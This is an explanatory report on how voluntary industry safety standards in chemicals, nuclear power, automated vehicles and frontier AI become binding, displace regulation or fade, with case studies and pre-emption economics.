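# What happened to industry safety standards written before regulation: automated vehicles, drones, biotechnology and frontier AI

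## What counts as a voluntary safety standard, and how can one become binding?

A voluntary safety standard is a written safety practice that firms adopt without being legally required to. Engineers have organised to write standards since the 1880s. ASTM International, a private standards body, has more than 12,000 standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, has adopted more than 23,000, on subjects from toothbrushes to nuclear power plants. The law professor Coglianese (2022) gives these counts in *Introduction to Voluntary Codes and Standards* and adds that such documents can shape behaviour as much as any public law.

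Most standards concern familiar products. New technologies are a harder case because there may be little or no law written for them. When automated vehicles, small drones, gene splicing and the most capable AI models first appeared, the people building them wrote their own safety practices or agreed to ones that officials had drafted. Some acted out of conviction, and others hoped to avoid stricter rules. Such practices can later become law, take the place of a law, or drop out of use. These outcomes are easy to confuse because people use "voluntary", "standard" and "adopted" to mean several different things.

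### Four kinds of document

Coglianese defines a standard as voluntary if it has no binding force of its own and a nongovernmental organisation wrote it. The second condition is too narrow for new technologies, where officials often draft or negotiate the text. The first condition is the one that matters for how such a text becomes law, and four kinds of document meet it.

A consensus standard is written by an open committee under the rules of a standards body such as ASTM, ISO or SAE International, the vehicle engineers' society. *OMB Circular A-119* (2016), the Office of Management and Budget's guidance to US federal agencies on using private standards, requires that interested parties can take part, no single interest dominates, members get notice and time to object, and there is a way to appeal. The committee must also reach consensus, meaning general agreement but not necessarily unanimity.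 At ASTM, a draft must pass votes at every level from task group to main committee. Anyone who votes against it must give a technical reason in writing, and the committee then either changes the draft or finds the objection unpersuasive.

A consortium's best practices look similar, but they come from a group of firms, often competitors, that writes or endorses shared practices. A consortium can work faster because it can choose its members and draft in private, but it often lacks one or more of the features in the circular. Agencies may still use its text, though under the circular they should consider how open the drafting process was. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, a group of companies developing driverless vehicles, and the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members make DNA to order, both write documents of this kind.

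In a pledge to a government, named companies promise officials to do certain things. Carmakers made one in 2016 about automatic emergency braking, and AI companies made one to the White House in July 2023. Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Samsung and Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025).

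A frontier AI framework is similar to these pledges. It is a developer's published document on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. The developer writes the framework itself and can revise it without anyone else's agreement. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) lists unilateral revision among the weaknesses of AI companies' commitments in general. Anyone checking a company against its framework therefore has to specify the version. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026), for example, cites version 3.4 of the framework from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which took effect in July 2026.

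Finally, a government agency can publish guidance that firms may ignore. *Automated Driving Systems*, from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes itself as "a nonregulatory approach to automated vehicle technology safety". Private companies were also free to ignore the guidelines on recombinant DNA (genetic material joined from different organisms) that the US National Institutes of Health issued in 1976. Coglianese excludes such texts from his definition because a government wrote them, but he concedes that the boundary is not sharp. For example, the research arm of the US Justice Department publishes what it regards as a "voluntary standard" for body armour.

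### Six routes to legal force

Incorporation by reference is the most direct way to make a voluntary standard binding. A legislature or agency names an outside document in a law or rule, and the document's contents then bind people as if they were part of that law or rule. The building code of Baltimore County, Maryland, for example, requires every generator to comply with two numbered fire-safety standards without reproducing their text. Coglianese notes that Congress has sometimes ordered agencies to incorporate standards this way. A 1970 statute required the new workplace safety regulator to adopt national consensus standards unless they would not improve safety or health, and a 2008 statute did much the same for ASTM's toy standards.

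With an accepted means of compliance, the regulator writes a rule that states the required result, then accepts a particular standard as one way to achieve it. A firm can still show compliance by another method. In *Accepted Means of Compliance; Airworthiness Standards* (2018), the Federal Aviation Administration accepted 63 such means for small aeroplanes, based on 30 ASTM standards. It accepted 46 of them as ASTM had published them and the other 17 with its own changes.

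Lawmakers can also copy the substance of a practice into a statute or regulation without citing the original, and they may alter it. The US freight railways' trade association has long defined a "key train" as one whose hazardous cargo calls for special operating precautions. Accident investigators recommended that federal regulators adopt the industry's key-train practices, and in 2015 the regulators issued a rule on trains carrying large volumes of flammable material. The industry's definition, as revised in 2013, covered more trains than the federal one, according to the Reason Foundation's *Policy discussions around rail safety regulation should consider the role of standards*.

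A government body can make a voluntary standard a condition of its grants or contracts, which binds the recipients but no one else. For instance, builders of federal offices have to meet the government's own building standards, whether or not those standards bind other builders.

Under a fifth arrangement, a law penalises firms that depart from their own published safety policies. The law may require each firm to publish a policy, or it may use the policies that firms already have. Because each firm still decides what its policy says, two competitors under the same statute can have quite different duties, and a firm can reduce its risk of a penalty by committing to less.

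The last route is through the courts. A judge or jury may consider an industry standard when deciding whether a firm took reasonable care, though the standard is seldom conclusive.

### Hardening, displacement and fading

Hardening means that a voluntary text, or its substance, acquires legal force by one of these routes. Some advocates of voluntary commitments want this to happen. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) credits Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI policy, with the argument that voluntary adoption could serve as a prototype for later regulation. A text can lose some of its substance as it hardens, as the narrower federal definition of a hazardous train suggests, so it matters which parts become binding.

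Displacement occurs when a voluntary standard delays, weakens or replaces a rule that government would otherwise have made. US consumer-product law sometimes requires this. Since 1981 the Consumer Product Safety Commission has had to rely on a voluntary standard instead of writing a mandatory one when the voluntary standard would adequately reduce the risk and firms are likely to substantially comply with it. If both conditions hold, the public may lose nothing. Elsewhere, displacement is hard to prove because it concerns a rule that was never written. There is fairly good evidence of it when an agency drops a proposal and cites a voluntary standard as the reason, but the absence of a rule is very little evidence by itself, since legislatures fail to act for many reasons.

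A standard fades when it loses its users or its relevance, perhaps because the technology has changed or the group that wrote it has dissolved. A faded standard has no legal effect.

A single document can have more than one of these outcomes over time. A pledge might delay a rule for five years and then supply most of the rule's content. An observer in the third year would see only displacement.

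### Signature, conduct and legal force

"Uptake", meaning the use of a standard, can refer to three separate measurements. Signature is how many firms have publicly endorsed the text, conduct is whether firms changed what they did, and legal force is whether any law now obliges them to follow it.

Suppose that twelve companies make delivery robots and ten of them sign a safety code that has no legal force. Under the code, a company must withdraw any model that has hit two pedestrians until an engineer has found the cause. A year later, an inspector finds from the records that six of the ten signatories had a model with two such collisions, and that one of the six withdrew it. Adoption of the code is high, at ten companies out of twelve, but compliance is only one out of six. Even that one withdrawal can't be credited to the code if the company already had the same policy before it signed.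 The other four signatories never faced the situation, so their records are no evidence either way.

Signatures are easy to count because companies announce them, but checking whether a company follows the standard takes more work. Standards professionals call this conformity assessment, and it can be anything from a supplier's own declaration to testing, inspection or certification by an outside body. The Office of Management and Budget states no general preference among these methods. Two firms that both report conformity may therefore have very different evidence for it. A list of signatories also misses firms that follow a standard without signing it.

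### Why "voluntary" is a matter of degree, and why adopted standards go stale

*Voluntary Versus Mandatory Standards*, a Virginia Tech report by Maheshwary, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2021), examined how institutions regulate fast-changing transport technologies. It concluded that voluntary and mandatory models are "different points along a continuum" and that agencies already have tools that mix the two. Thierer's *Soft Law in U.S. ICT Sectors* (2020) reached a similar view of information technology, where officials often press for a set of practices and leave industry to fill in the details.

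Standards vary in how voluntary they are. A manufacturer may decline to use an accepted means of compliance, but it must then satisfy the regulator that its own method meets the rule. A funding condition is close to compulsory for a university laboratory that depends on grants, while a company with private capital can ignore it. Even a simple pledge may be less voluntary than it looks if firms sign under regulatory threat, meaning they believe government may impose a rule if they do not act.

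Making a standard more binding can leave its text out of date. Standards bodies revise their documents regularly; ASTM's policy is to put each standard to a new ballot within five years. But under the Office of the Federal Register's *Incorporation by Reference* (2018), a federal regulation that incorporates a standard covers only the edition that the office approved, and later revisions are "not included". An agency that wants to use a newer edition must publish a notice and amend the Code of Federal Regulations.

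The gap can be large in rail. The Reason Foundation found that the median standard in the railways' own manual of nearly 750 standards was last revised in 2012, while the median edition among the more than 150 private standards cited in federal rail rules was from 2001. The foundation calls this a "roughly 10-year lag" but acknowledges that the two groups are not quite comparable, because the federal one includes standards from bodies other than the railway association. The figure also compares medians rather than tracking individual standards over time. The foundation uses it to argue against new rail mandates, and an older edition is not always less safe. Still, the rule on editions explains how such a lag arises.

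Regulators can shorten the delay. For train brakes, the railways may ask for an update, and if nobody objects during a 60-day comment period, the change takes effect 15 days later. If even one comment objects, the request goes to the rail regulator, which has no firm deadline for deciding. Most rail rules that cite private standards have no such quick procedure. Under the aviation agency's 2018 notice, the agency's acceptance of an ASTM standard carries over if ASTM reapproves the standard without technical change or corrects only its wording.

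The main voluntary texts in the four fields, with their authors and dates, are these:

| Document | Author | Year | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment on automatic emergency braking | Carmakers, with NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety | 2016 | Automated vehicles |
| *Automated Driving Systems* guidance | NHTSA | 2017 | Automated vehicles |
| Best practices for automated vehicles | Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium | From 2019 | Automated vehicles |
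| Remote identification standard F3411 | ASTM International | 2019 | Drones |
| Remote identification practice F3586 | ASTM International | 2022 | Drones |
| Guidelines on recombinant DNA research | US National Institutes of Health | 1976 | Biotechnology |
| Harmonized Screening Protocol for DNA orders | International Gene Synthesis Consortium | 2009 | Biotechnology |
| White House voluntary commitments | AI companies, with the White House | 2023 | Frontier AI |
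| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | AI companies, with the UK and South Korean governments | 2024 | Frontier AI |
| Frontier AI frameworks | Individual AI developers | From 2023 | Frontier AI |

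## Why do firms write their own safety rules, and what happened in older industries?

A company that signs a voluntary safety standard takes on costs that no law requires. Researchers have offered five main explanations for why companies do this, and several can apply to the same standard. Each leads to a different expectation about whether firms will follow the standard after signing it and whether a law will come later.

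### Five reasons to write a standard

Firms may write their own safety rules to avoid government regulation. If an industry is already addressing a danger, legislators have less reason to act, and the industry keeps control of the details. Firms with this motive can be expected to do more as the threat of regulation grows, but never more than is needed to prevent it.

Firms in the same industry also share a reputation. Between 1980 and 1990, favourable opinion of the US chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), people did not distinguish one chemical company from another unless they lived near a plant. One company's accident could therefore damage all of them. Nash studied the environmental codes of US trade associations and found that the codes arose only in industries that citizens and government distrusted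 or thought inherently unsafe. But a careless firm benefits from a better reputation without contributing to it. In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) describes two further problems: adverse selection, in which the worst firms have the most reason to join because membership disguises their record, and moral hazard, in which members stop trying once they have the reputational benefit of membership.

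Some standards exist so that different companies' products will work together. When much of Baltimore burned in 1904, the United States had more than 600 standards for fitting fire hoses to hydrants, and some crews could not connect their hoses. Companies mostly follow standards like this without being forced to, because few customers will buy a hose that doesn't fit their hydrants. The market seldom enforces safety practices in this way, since a chemical plant that skips an inspection can still sell to the same customers.

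Liability is another motive. After an accident, a firm can point to an industry code as evidence that it followed accepted practice. King and Lenox describe this as a form of insurance, which would be most valuable to the firms most likely to have accidents. But a code can hurt a firm in court if the firm signed it and then ignored it.

Finally, a standard can impose costs on less careful rivals. A firm that already pays for good safety equipment gains if its competitors have to buy the same. A requirement can also favor larger firms, which spread its cost over more units. Suppose documenting a product's safety costs $2 million. A company that sells a million units pays $2 per unit, while one that sells ten thousand pays $200. The larger company might welcome the requirement, but a voluntary standard can't force the smaller one to comply. Firms with this motive therefore have a reason to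 ask for a law, which makes the standard more likely to harden into law.

Some voluntary effort can be explained by cost savings rather than strategy. In *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, Lyon suggests that pollution may be a symptom of wasteful production, so a firm that cuts pollution also cuts its costs. A code limited to such changes may have high compliance but little effect, because firms would have made them anyway.

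### How voluntary effort can pre-empt a rule

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, built an economic model of how firms head off regulation. In a standard model of market entry, an established company keeps competitors out by making entry less profitable. Here, the potential entrants are citizens who might take political action, and firms deter them from doing so by making them better off.

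In a simplified version, firms first choose a level of voluntary effort. Citizens then compare it with the rule they could win by campaigning, and they campaign only if the improvement is worth the resources needed to organise, including the time it takes to understand the problem, find allies and lobby. If they campaign, the government imposes the rule. Otherwise, the voluntary effort stands.

Suppose the rule is worth R to citizens, firms' voluntary effort is worth V to them, and organising costs them C. Citizens campaign only if R − V > C. Firms can work this out in advance, so they offer V = R − C, the smallest amount that prevents a campaign.

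Suppose the rule is worth 100 to citizens and campaigning for it costs them 30, so a successful campaign leaves them with 70. If the firms' voluntary effort is worth 70 to them, citizens gain nothing by campaigning, and there is no rule. If it is worth only 60, they gain 10 by campaigning and will do so. Firms will therefore provide the 70 as long as it costs them less than complying with the rule. Citizens end up as well off as if they had campaigned and won, because they avoid the cost of campaigning.

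Now an accident makes the danger widely known, and the cost of organising falls to 10. A campaign would leave citizens with 90, so an effort worth 70 no longer satisfies them. Firms have to raise it to 90 or accept the rule. If each unit of effort costs them one unit of money, pre-emption saved them 30 before the accident but saves them only 10 after it. An industry that had to spend 15 on making its own members comply would have found pre-emption worthwhile before the accident but not afterwards.

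In the model, a voluntary standard would displace regulation where firms face a credible threat of regulation but citizens find it costly to organise. The standard would be weaker than the rule it displaces by an amount equal to the cost of organising. If organising costs 100 or more, firms need not offer anything, so an industry may have no safety code because nobody is threatening to regulate it.

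If the model is right, voluntary rules should become law after accidents and other events that make it easier for people to organise, and the law should demand more than the voluntary text did. The model gives lawmakers no reason to copy that text. If they copy it unchanged, there must be a reason outside the model, such as large firms' wish to bind their smaller rivals or the convenience of a ready-made draft.

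Maxwell and colleagues tested the model on releases of toxic chemicals. They used growth in conservation group membership as a proxy for the threat of regulation, and found that a greater threat led firms to release less. This is fair evidence that firms respond to pressure, but weaker evidence that a rule would otherwise have followed, since conservation groups can also embarrass a company or sue it under existing law.

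The simplified model also leaves out two problems. It treats the industry as a single firm, although each company would prefer to leave the effort worth 70 to its competitors. It also assumes that citizens can tell how much firms are doing. If citizens can't distinguish an effort worth 70 from one worth 40, firms need only publish a standard that appears to be worth 70. Researchers have been able to study both problems in the chemical industry because the US government collects figures on what each plant releases.

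### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Five years later the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main US trade body, created a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. It consisted of ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them.

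The codes told companies what programmes to run but set no limits on pollution. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a company could arguably comply by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress each year and their chief executives signed the results, but no outsider had to check them. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply, and antitrust law limited the penalties it could use.

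King and Lenox compared members with other US chemical companies, using data from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register to which factories must report their emissions. The data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. Only 130 of these firms were members in 1990, but they owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then measured how far each plant's emissions were above or below the level expected for its size and line of business.

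Firms that polluted heavily for their line of business were more likely to be members, as adverse selection would predict. In the basic comparison, members also improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, but with that control the estimate depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The results are therefore good reason to doubt that the programme sped up its members' progress, but weaker evidence that it slowed them down. Emissions across the whole industry, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half, so a member could truthfully report great progress while doing no better than firms outside the programme.

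King and Lenox acknowledged that members might have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, which would make members look dirtier. Responsible Care may also have affected non-members. They improved faster after 1990 than before, and King and Lenox suggested that the programme might have drawn outsiders' attention to them. If so, comparing the two groups would miss some of the programme's benefit.

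Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, objected that firms choose whether to join. The programme may look worse than it is if companies join for help because they are struggling to cut their pollution, or better if they join to get credit for cuts they were going to make anyway. The two researchers also distrusted the production figures in the federal register, because a plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

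The economists solved this problem by using the fact that companies join as a whole, while each plant has its own circumstances. If officials in New Jersey press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there, Dow becomes more likely to join Responsible Care. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a participant too, for reasons unrelated to conditions in Louisiana. The economists used outside influences like this to estimate how participation affected a plant, without confusing the programme's effect with the company's reasons for joining.

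An early draft of the study, covering 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, found no average reduction in pollution relative to plant size. In some versions of the analysis, toxic air pollution by that measure was 7–9% higher at participating plants. The finished study covered 3,278 plants and found that participating plants produced 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than statistically equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution in the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the gap equalled nearly four years of the usual decline.

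The exact figure changed between versions, so it may not be reliable, but neither version found an average benefit. Both used the number of employees as a rough substitute for output. The method also fails if pressure on one plant directly affects its sister plants. Dow might apply what it learned in New Jersey to Louisiana, which would make the programme look more effective than it was, or it might move its dirtiest production to Louisiana, which would make the programme look less effective.

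The same two economists also studied accidents, where the programme appeared to help. Across 2,963 plants over the same years, they estimated that participation reduced accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69.3%. Matching participants with similar non-participants gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100, so the size of the benefit is quite uncertain. The results for accidents and emissions may differ because an explosion makes the news and harms every chemical company, while a gradual rise in emissions attracts little attention. Companies that wanted to protect a shared reputation would have had more reason to prevent explosions.

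The association made independent certification compulsory from 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared participants with other plants before and after the change, using 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They found no discernible average effect on emissions. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, a similar comparison of 1,460 plants, found no significant effect on accidents. These results don't rule out a small benefit, but they suggest that an outside check may not be enough to make a voluntary code work. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue for outside audits of AI developers, partly because of the record of companies "checking their own homework" in other industries. The effect of an audit may depend a lot on what the auditor checks, because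 an auditor can confirm that a plant has a waste-reduction programme even if the plant releases as much waste as before.

### Peer inspection in the nuclear industry

Nuclear utilities gave far more power to their own organisation, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). President Carter set up a panel after the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant, and its recommendation for an industry safety body led to INPO, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

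INPO inspects each plant with teams that include staff from other utilities. According to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, the industry helps develop the standards but INPO makes the decisions. Its reports are confidential, but its ratings affect what a plant pays for insurance. If a plant does not improve, INPO can escalate the matter to the company's board, and its pressure can lead to a shutdown. Some members challenged INPO in its first five years, but after a review by senior executives, the industry gave it more authority.

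The utilities were unusually well placed to do this. According to a description published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), their group has just 27 members, who recognised that one utility's actions affect all of them. Government regulation also limited competition between them, so a utility that spent more on safety had less reason to fear losing business to a cheaper rival. The chemical association had several times as many members, and they made very different products.

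INPO could also make credible threats, despite having no legal power of its own, because a federal regulator, the NRC, could act on its assessments. INPO twice chose to show the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees, whose work King and Lenox discuss, called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. That judgement is difficult to test because every utility with a nuclear plant joined, leaving no non-members for comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that this problem is common in concentrated industries, where nearly all firms tend to adopt a programme at once. Federal oversight also changed after Three Mile Island, so later improvements cannot all be attributed to INPO.

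INPO did not replace the regulator. It wrote part of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. Other industries have found the arrangement hard to copy. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a presidential commission asked whether oil companies could create a similar body "as a supplement to government oversight", according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. In 2016 the National Academies' *Sustaining Strong Safety Culture for Offshore Oil and Gas Operations* was still urging the industry to create the independent safety organisation, with no advocacy role, that the commission had recommended.

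### What changes when there is no regulator yet

Chemical makers and nuclear utilities already had regulators when they set up these programmes. In a new industry there may be no agency with the power to shut down an unsafe operation, so a private inspector would have no regulator to report it to. An organisation like INPO would then have to rely on embarrassment, insurance or expulsion.

There may also be no figures comparable to those on toxic releases. King and Lenox thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. Without such figures, signatures may be outsiders' only measure of uptake.

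The pre-emption model is also harder to apply when there is no regulator. Citizens who want a rule may first have to persuade a legislature to create an agency or give an existing one new powers. This makes organising harder, so firms can pre-empt a rule with less effort. But some new products are illegal until a regulator permits them. A company that cannot sell its product without a rule has a strong reason to help write one, and the model does not account for firms that want to be regulated. The four newer fields include examples of both situations.

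### Can self-regulation help a new industry grow?

Responsible Care and INPO protected businesses that already existed. A new industry may need shared standards before it can attract customers or investors, and some people defend self-regulation for this reason. Private standards can give companies enough certainty to invest, and companies can revise them faster than an agency can revise a rule. They can also cross national borders and cover a whole supply chain, where government might need several agencies to act together. Supporters of self-regulation also see an important role for public bodies, which they think should encourage companies to write standards, settle conflicts between standards and fill the gaps. They cite hydrogen fuel, the internet and hydraulic fracturing as examples.

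A lack of standards seems to have hindered California's attempt to promote hydrogen cars. A 2005 state plan aimed for 250 fuelling stations and eventually 20,000 vehicles. The state spent $125 million and got about 50 stations and 9,000 vehicles. The National Fire Protection Association, a private standards body, did not finish its hydrogen code until 2011, and California adopted it only in 2014. Early developers had no standard practice to follow when they applied for permits, which probably added to their costs.

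But hydrogen cars had other problems. Drivers did not want cars they couldn't refuel, and companies did not want to build stations until there were enough cars to use them. Battery cars then took much of the market. By 2022 there were 393 hydrogen standards worldwide for an industry that still barely existed, so standards are not enough by themselves. The case is better evidence that public bodies can improve private standards. The fire association used risk models from Sandia, a US national laboratory, to revise its rules on how far hydrogen tanks must be from people and buildings.

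The internet is a stronger example of growth. University researchers working for the US military began developing its technical standards in 1968, through an open process whose early participants were mostly graduate students. Their successors formed the Internet Engineering Task Force, which still lets anyone take part. The task force does not meet the federal definition of a consensus body because it has no formal rule for balancing different interests. Its communication standard, TCP/IP, became the basis of the whole network instead of a rival standard from ISO.

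TCP/IP is an interface standard, though, so a computer that does not use it cannot communicate with the others. Shared rules about harmful material online have been much less successful, because a website that ignores them works just as well. The internet is therefore evidence that private standards can coordinate an industry, but it offers little evidence that they can make one safe. The government also did more than steer, since it paid for the original network.

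Hydraulic fracturing, which releases oil and gas by pumping fluid into rock at high pressure, is the clearest of the three cases of hardening. Drilling expanded rapidly in the mid-2000s, when few states had environmental rules written for it. Some local governments responded with bans or moratoria, many of which had difficulty surviving court challenges. Others allowed drilling and later wrote into law many of the standards that companies already followed. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, had published these standards, which covered subjects such as well construction, waste pits and blowout prevention.

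The institute, however, already had long experience of conventional drilling to adapt, and it has more than 800 standards. Congress also helped the boom by exempting fracturing from the Safe Drinking Water Act after a court had ruled that the Act applied. No private standard could have removed that federal constraint, so the growth that followed is poor evidence of what self-regulation can achieve.

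## What became of the automated vehicle industry's safety documents?

US carmakers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, which cover brakes, mirrors, seat belts, airbags and much else. Under the European system, known as type approval, a public authority has to approve a new model before the manufacturer can sell it.

Self-certification left few obstacles to putting a driverless car on American roads. The federal standards were written for cars with human drivers, so they don't cover how well software must drive. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016), there was "no specific federal legal barrier" to selling an automated car that met the existing standards and kept a conventional design. NHTSA, the department's road safety regulator, could order a recall if the car later proved unreasonably dangerous, but it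 had no driving test for the car to pass before it was sold.

Engineers had at least agreed on how to classify these vehicles. SAE International's standard J3016 sorts them into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car can steer and control its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. A Level 3 system monitors the road itself, but a person must be ready to take over when alerted. A Level 4 car doesn't need anyone ready to take over, but it can drive itself only under certain conditions, such as within one city. A Level 5 car could drive itself everywhere, but nobody sells one. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis at Level 4.

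### Self-assessments that nobody had to file

The U.S. Department of Transportation issued its 2016 policy as guidance because a formal rule would have taken longer. The policy asked developers for a safety assessment, and the department left open making parts of it binding later. *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* replaced the policy a year later. It listed 12 safety elements, including cybersecurity, crashworthiness and what the car does when something fails, and encouraged each developer to publish a "voluntary safety self-assessment" covering them. The new guidance had "no compliance requirement or enforcement mechanism". Developers did not have to file an assessment, either before testing or later, and no official would approve what they wrote.

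A filing could also contain very little. For each element, the department encouraged the company to acknowledge either that it had considered the element during development or that it did not apply. The department hoped for concise information on how the company had dealt with each element, but it set no thresholds and required no test results. One honest sentence about cybersecurity would have been roughly what the guidance asked for on that subject. The department described the assessments as an opportunity for companies to "showcase their approach to safety". Readers can compare how two companies describe their work, but they have no common measure for deciding which car is safer.

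By March 2026, 33 companies had filed assessments, and 24 of the assessments were publicly available, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026). The number of filings shows how many companies took part, but the participation rate is hard to calculate because the guidance covered carmakers, software developers, suppliers, taxi fleets and anyone else offering automated driving, and firms keep entering and leaving the business.

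NHTSA gets more useful information from a standing order it issued in 2021 than from voluntary self-assessments, which need not mention crashes. The order requires companies to report certain crashes if automation was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. In May 2026 the agency opened an investigation into Avride, a developer whose cars had crashed in Texas, after reviewing its crash reports and footage of several incidents. The law firm Covington (2026) describes the crashes as involving basic skills such as changing lanes and responding to stationary objects.

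The guidance may also have helped keep its own contents out of the law. The department "strongly encourages States not to codify" it and asks them to leave the safety design and performance of automated vehicles to federal regulators, but those regulators then set no performance requirement. In 2020 NHTSA asked for comments on a framework that would include a performance threshold, and in March 2026 it was still analysing the comments.

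The evidence for displacement is weak, even though this looks like it. In January 2025, NHTSA gave a technical reason for the lack of performance standards, writing that the necessary "data, methods, and metrics" did not yet exist. That could be true whether or not any company had filed a self-assessment. States also went ahead with legislation, and by February 2026, 43 had passed laws on automated vehicles, though these differ widely in what they permit and whether they require a backup driver.

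### The consortium's best practices

SAE International, Ford, General Motors and Toyota founded the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium in April 2019. Daimler, Lyft, Honda, Volkswagen and Uber's self-driving unit had joined by the end of the year. Waymo did not join until January 2023. The founders wanted to agree on safety practices before driverless cars became common, and expected this to speed up the writing of formal industry standards.

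The consortium's first best practice, published in November 2019, sets out how companies should select, train and supervise the people who sit in test cars and take over when the software fails. Later documents cover describing the conditions in which a car can drive itself, letting a passenger stop the car in an emergency, managing the risks of software changes, helping a car remotely, and preparing police and firefighters to deal with a driverless car. One from July 2023 covers monitoring a fleet after launch and fixing problems promptly. The consortium (AVSC) describes most of these documents as frameworks or processes, and they resemble the chemical industry's Responsible Care codes in this respect.

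In 2019 the consortium announced that all its members would support its best practices in their own safety operations. This is a form of signature. For evidence of influence, AVSC's *Stepping Forward for Safer Automated Vehicle Deployments* offers more than 25,000 downloads from 30 countries, divided by type of organisation:

| Type of organisation | Share of downloads |
|---|---|
| Suppliers | 22% |
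| Carmakers and technology companies | 15% |
| Academia | 12% |
| Government | 12% |
| Associations | 9% |
| Media | 8% |
| Insurance | 2% |
| Other | 20% |

If these shares apply to the whole total, people in government downloaded the documents about 3,000 times. That suggests some official interest, but it doesn't show whether officials used the documents to draft rules or even opened them. A single engineer who downloads ten documents may count ten times. The shares are even less informative than the total, because the government's share would rise if fewer journalists visited the site, even with no change in officials' interest. The figures also don't separate members from other companies, so the 15% for carmakers and technology companies could come largely from firms that had already agreed to support the practices.

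Measuring conduct would require different evidence. For the best practice on test drivers, an inspector could compare each member's training records from before and after November 2019, then do the same at companies that never joined. The consortium has publicised one partial check. In 2021 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Argo AI, a developer of self-driving cars, and found that its procedures for test drivers met the best practice and a related SAE standard. The auditors cited Argo's four-week training course. The audit is good evidence about Argo's procedures, but it doesn't show whether the best practice changed them, and it doesn't cover the software that drove the test cars.

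The consortium's texts have had little visible legal effect. NHTSA staff indicated in 2026 that the agency would seek comments on updated guidance about remote assistance and emergency responders, and the consortium has written best practices on both. The agency could borrow from them, but the result would still be guidance, which is not legally binding.

A dispute over the term "behavioral competency" also suggests that the industry does not treat these texts as settled. In 2021 the consortium published a best practice for evaluating an automated vehicle's behavioral competencies, meaning its ability to handle particular driving tasks. A draft UN regulation later used the same term. In its comments to NHTSA, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the US carmakers' trade association, objected that the concept "lacks a clear methodology for objective measurement". The two positions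 are compatible, because a company can use a framework without a pass mark for its own evaluations. But regulators are unlikely to adopt the consortium's method if the carmakers' association does not recommend it.

SAE's J3016 has done much better. NHTSA adopted its levels in both sets of guidance and has used them in proposed rules. The alliance found that the core definitions in the UN draft were in line with J3016 and related ISO documents. Like the standard for fire hoses, J3016 is useful because everyone uses the same one, so regulators had good reason to adopt it and companies had little reason to resist. Its levels classify cars by who does the driving and don't measure how well they drive.

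### Ten years of federal proposals

The Congressional Research Service counted 11 federal rulemakings on automated vehicles since 2018. By March 2026, NHTSA had finished one, a 2022 rule that adapted the crash protection standards to vehicles with automated driving systems.

Most of NHTSA's proposals in 2026 would remove old requirements. A car with no manual controls would not have to show which gear it was in or keep its windscreen clear, since it would have no driver. It could carry its tyre information on the left side instead of the "driver's side". It would not need a hand- or foot-operated brake, but it would have to meet the same stopping distances. The proposals would let companies build cars without steering wheels, but they include no tests of how those cars drive. The agency calls whether the software applies the brakes when it should "an independent question".

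Existing federal standards prohibit cars without manual controls, so companies that want to build them can't just follow a voluntary standard. They can apply for an exemption covering up to 2,500 vehicles a year. By March 2026 NHTSA had granted one under its commercial programme. Zoox, which makes a robotaxi of this kind, applied in September 2025 and was still waiting at the end of June 2026. Unlike a company that puts its software in an ordinary car, Zoox needs federal permission before it can charge for rides.

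NHTSA also tried to build a stronger voluntary programme. In January 2025 it proposed AV STEP, under which companies could have let the agency evaluate their vehicles. Participants could have received exemptions from federal standards, and the agency would have gained information for writing future ones. NHTSA withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026. In its withdrawal notice, it cited industry comments suggesting that few companies would take part, and safety advocates' view that a voluntary programme would not be comprehensive enough.

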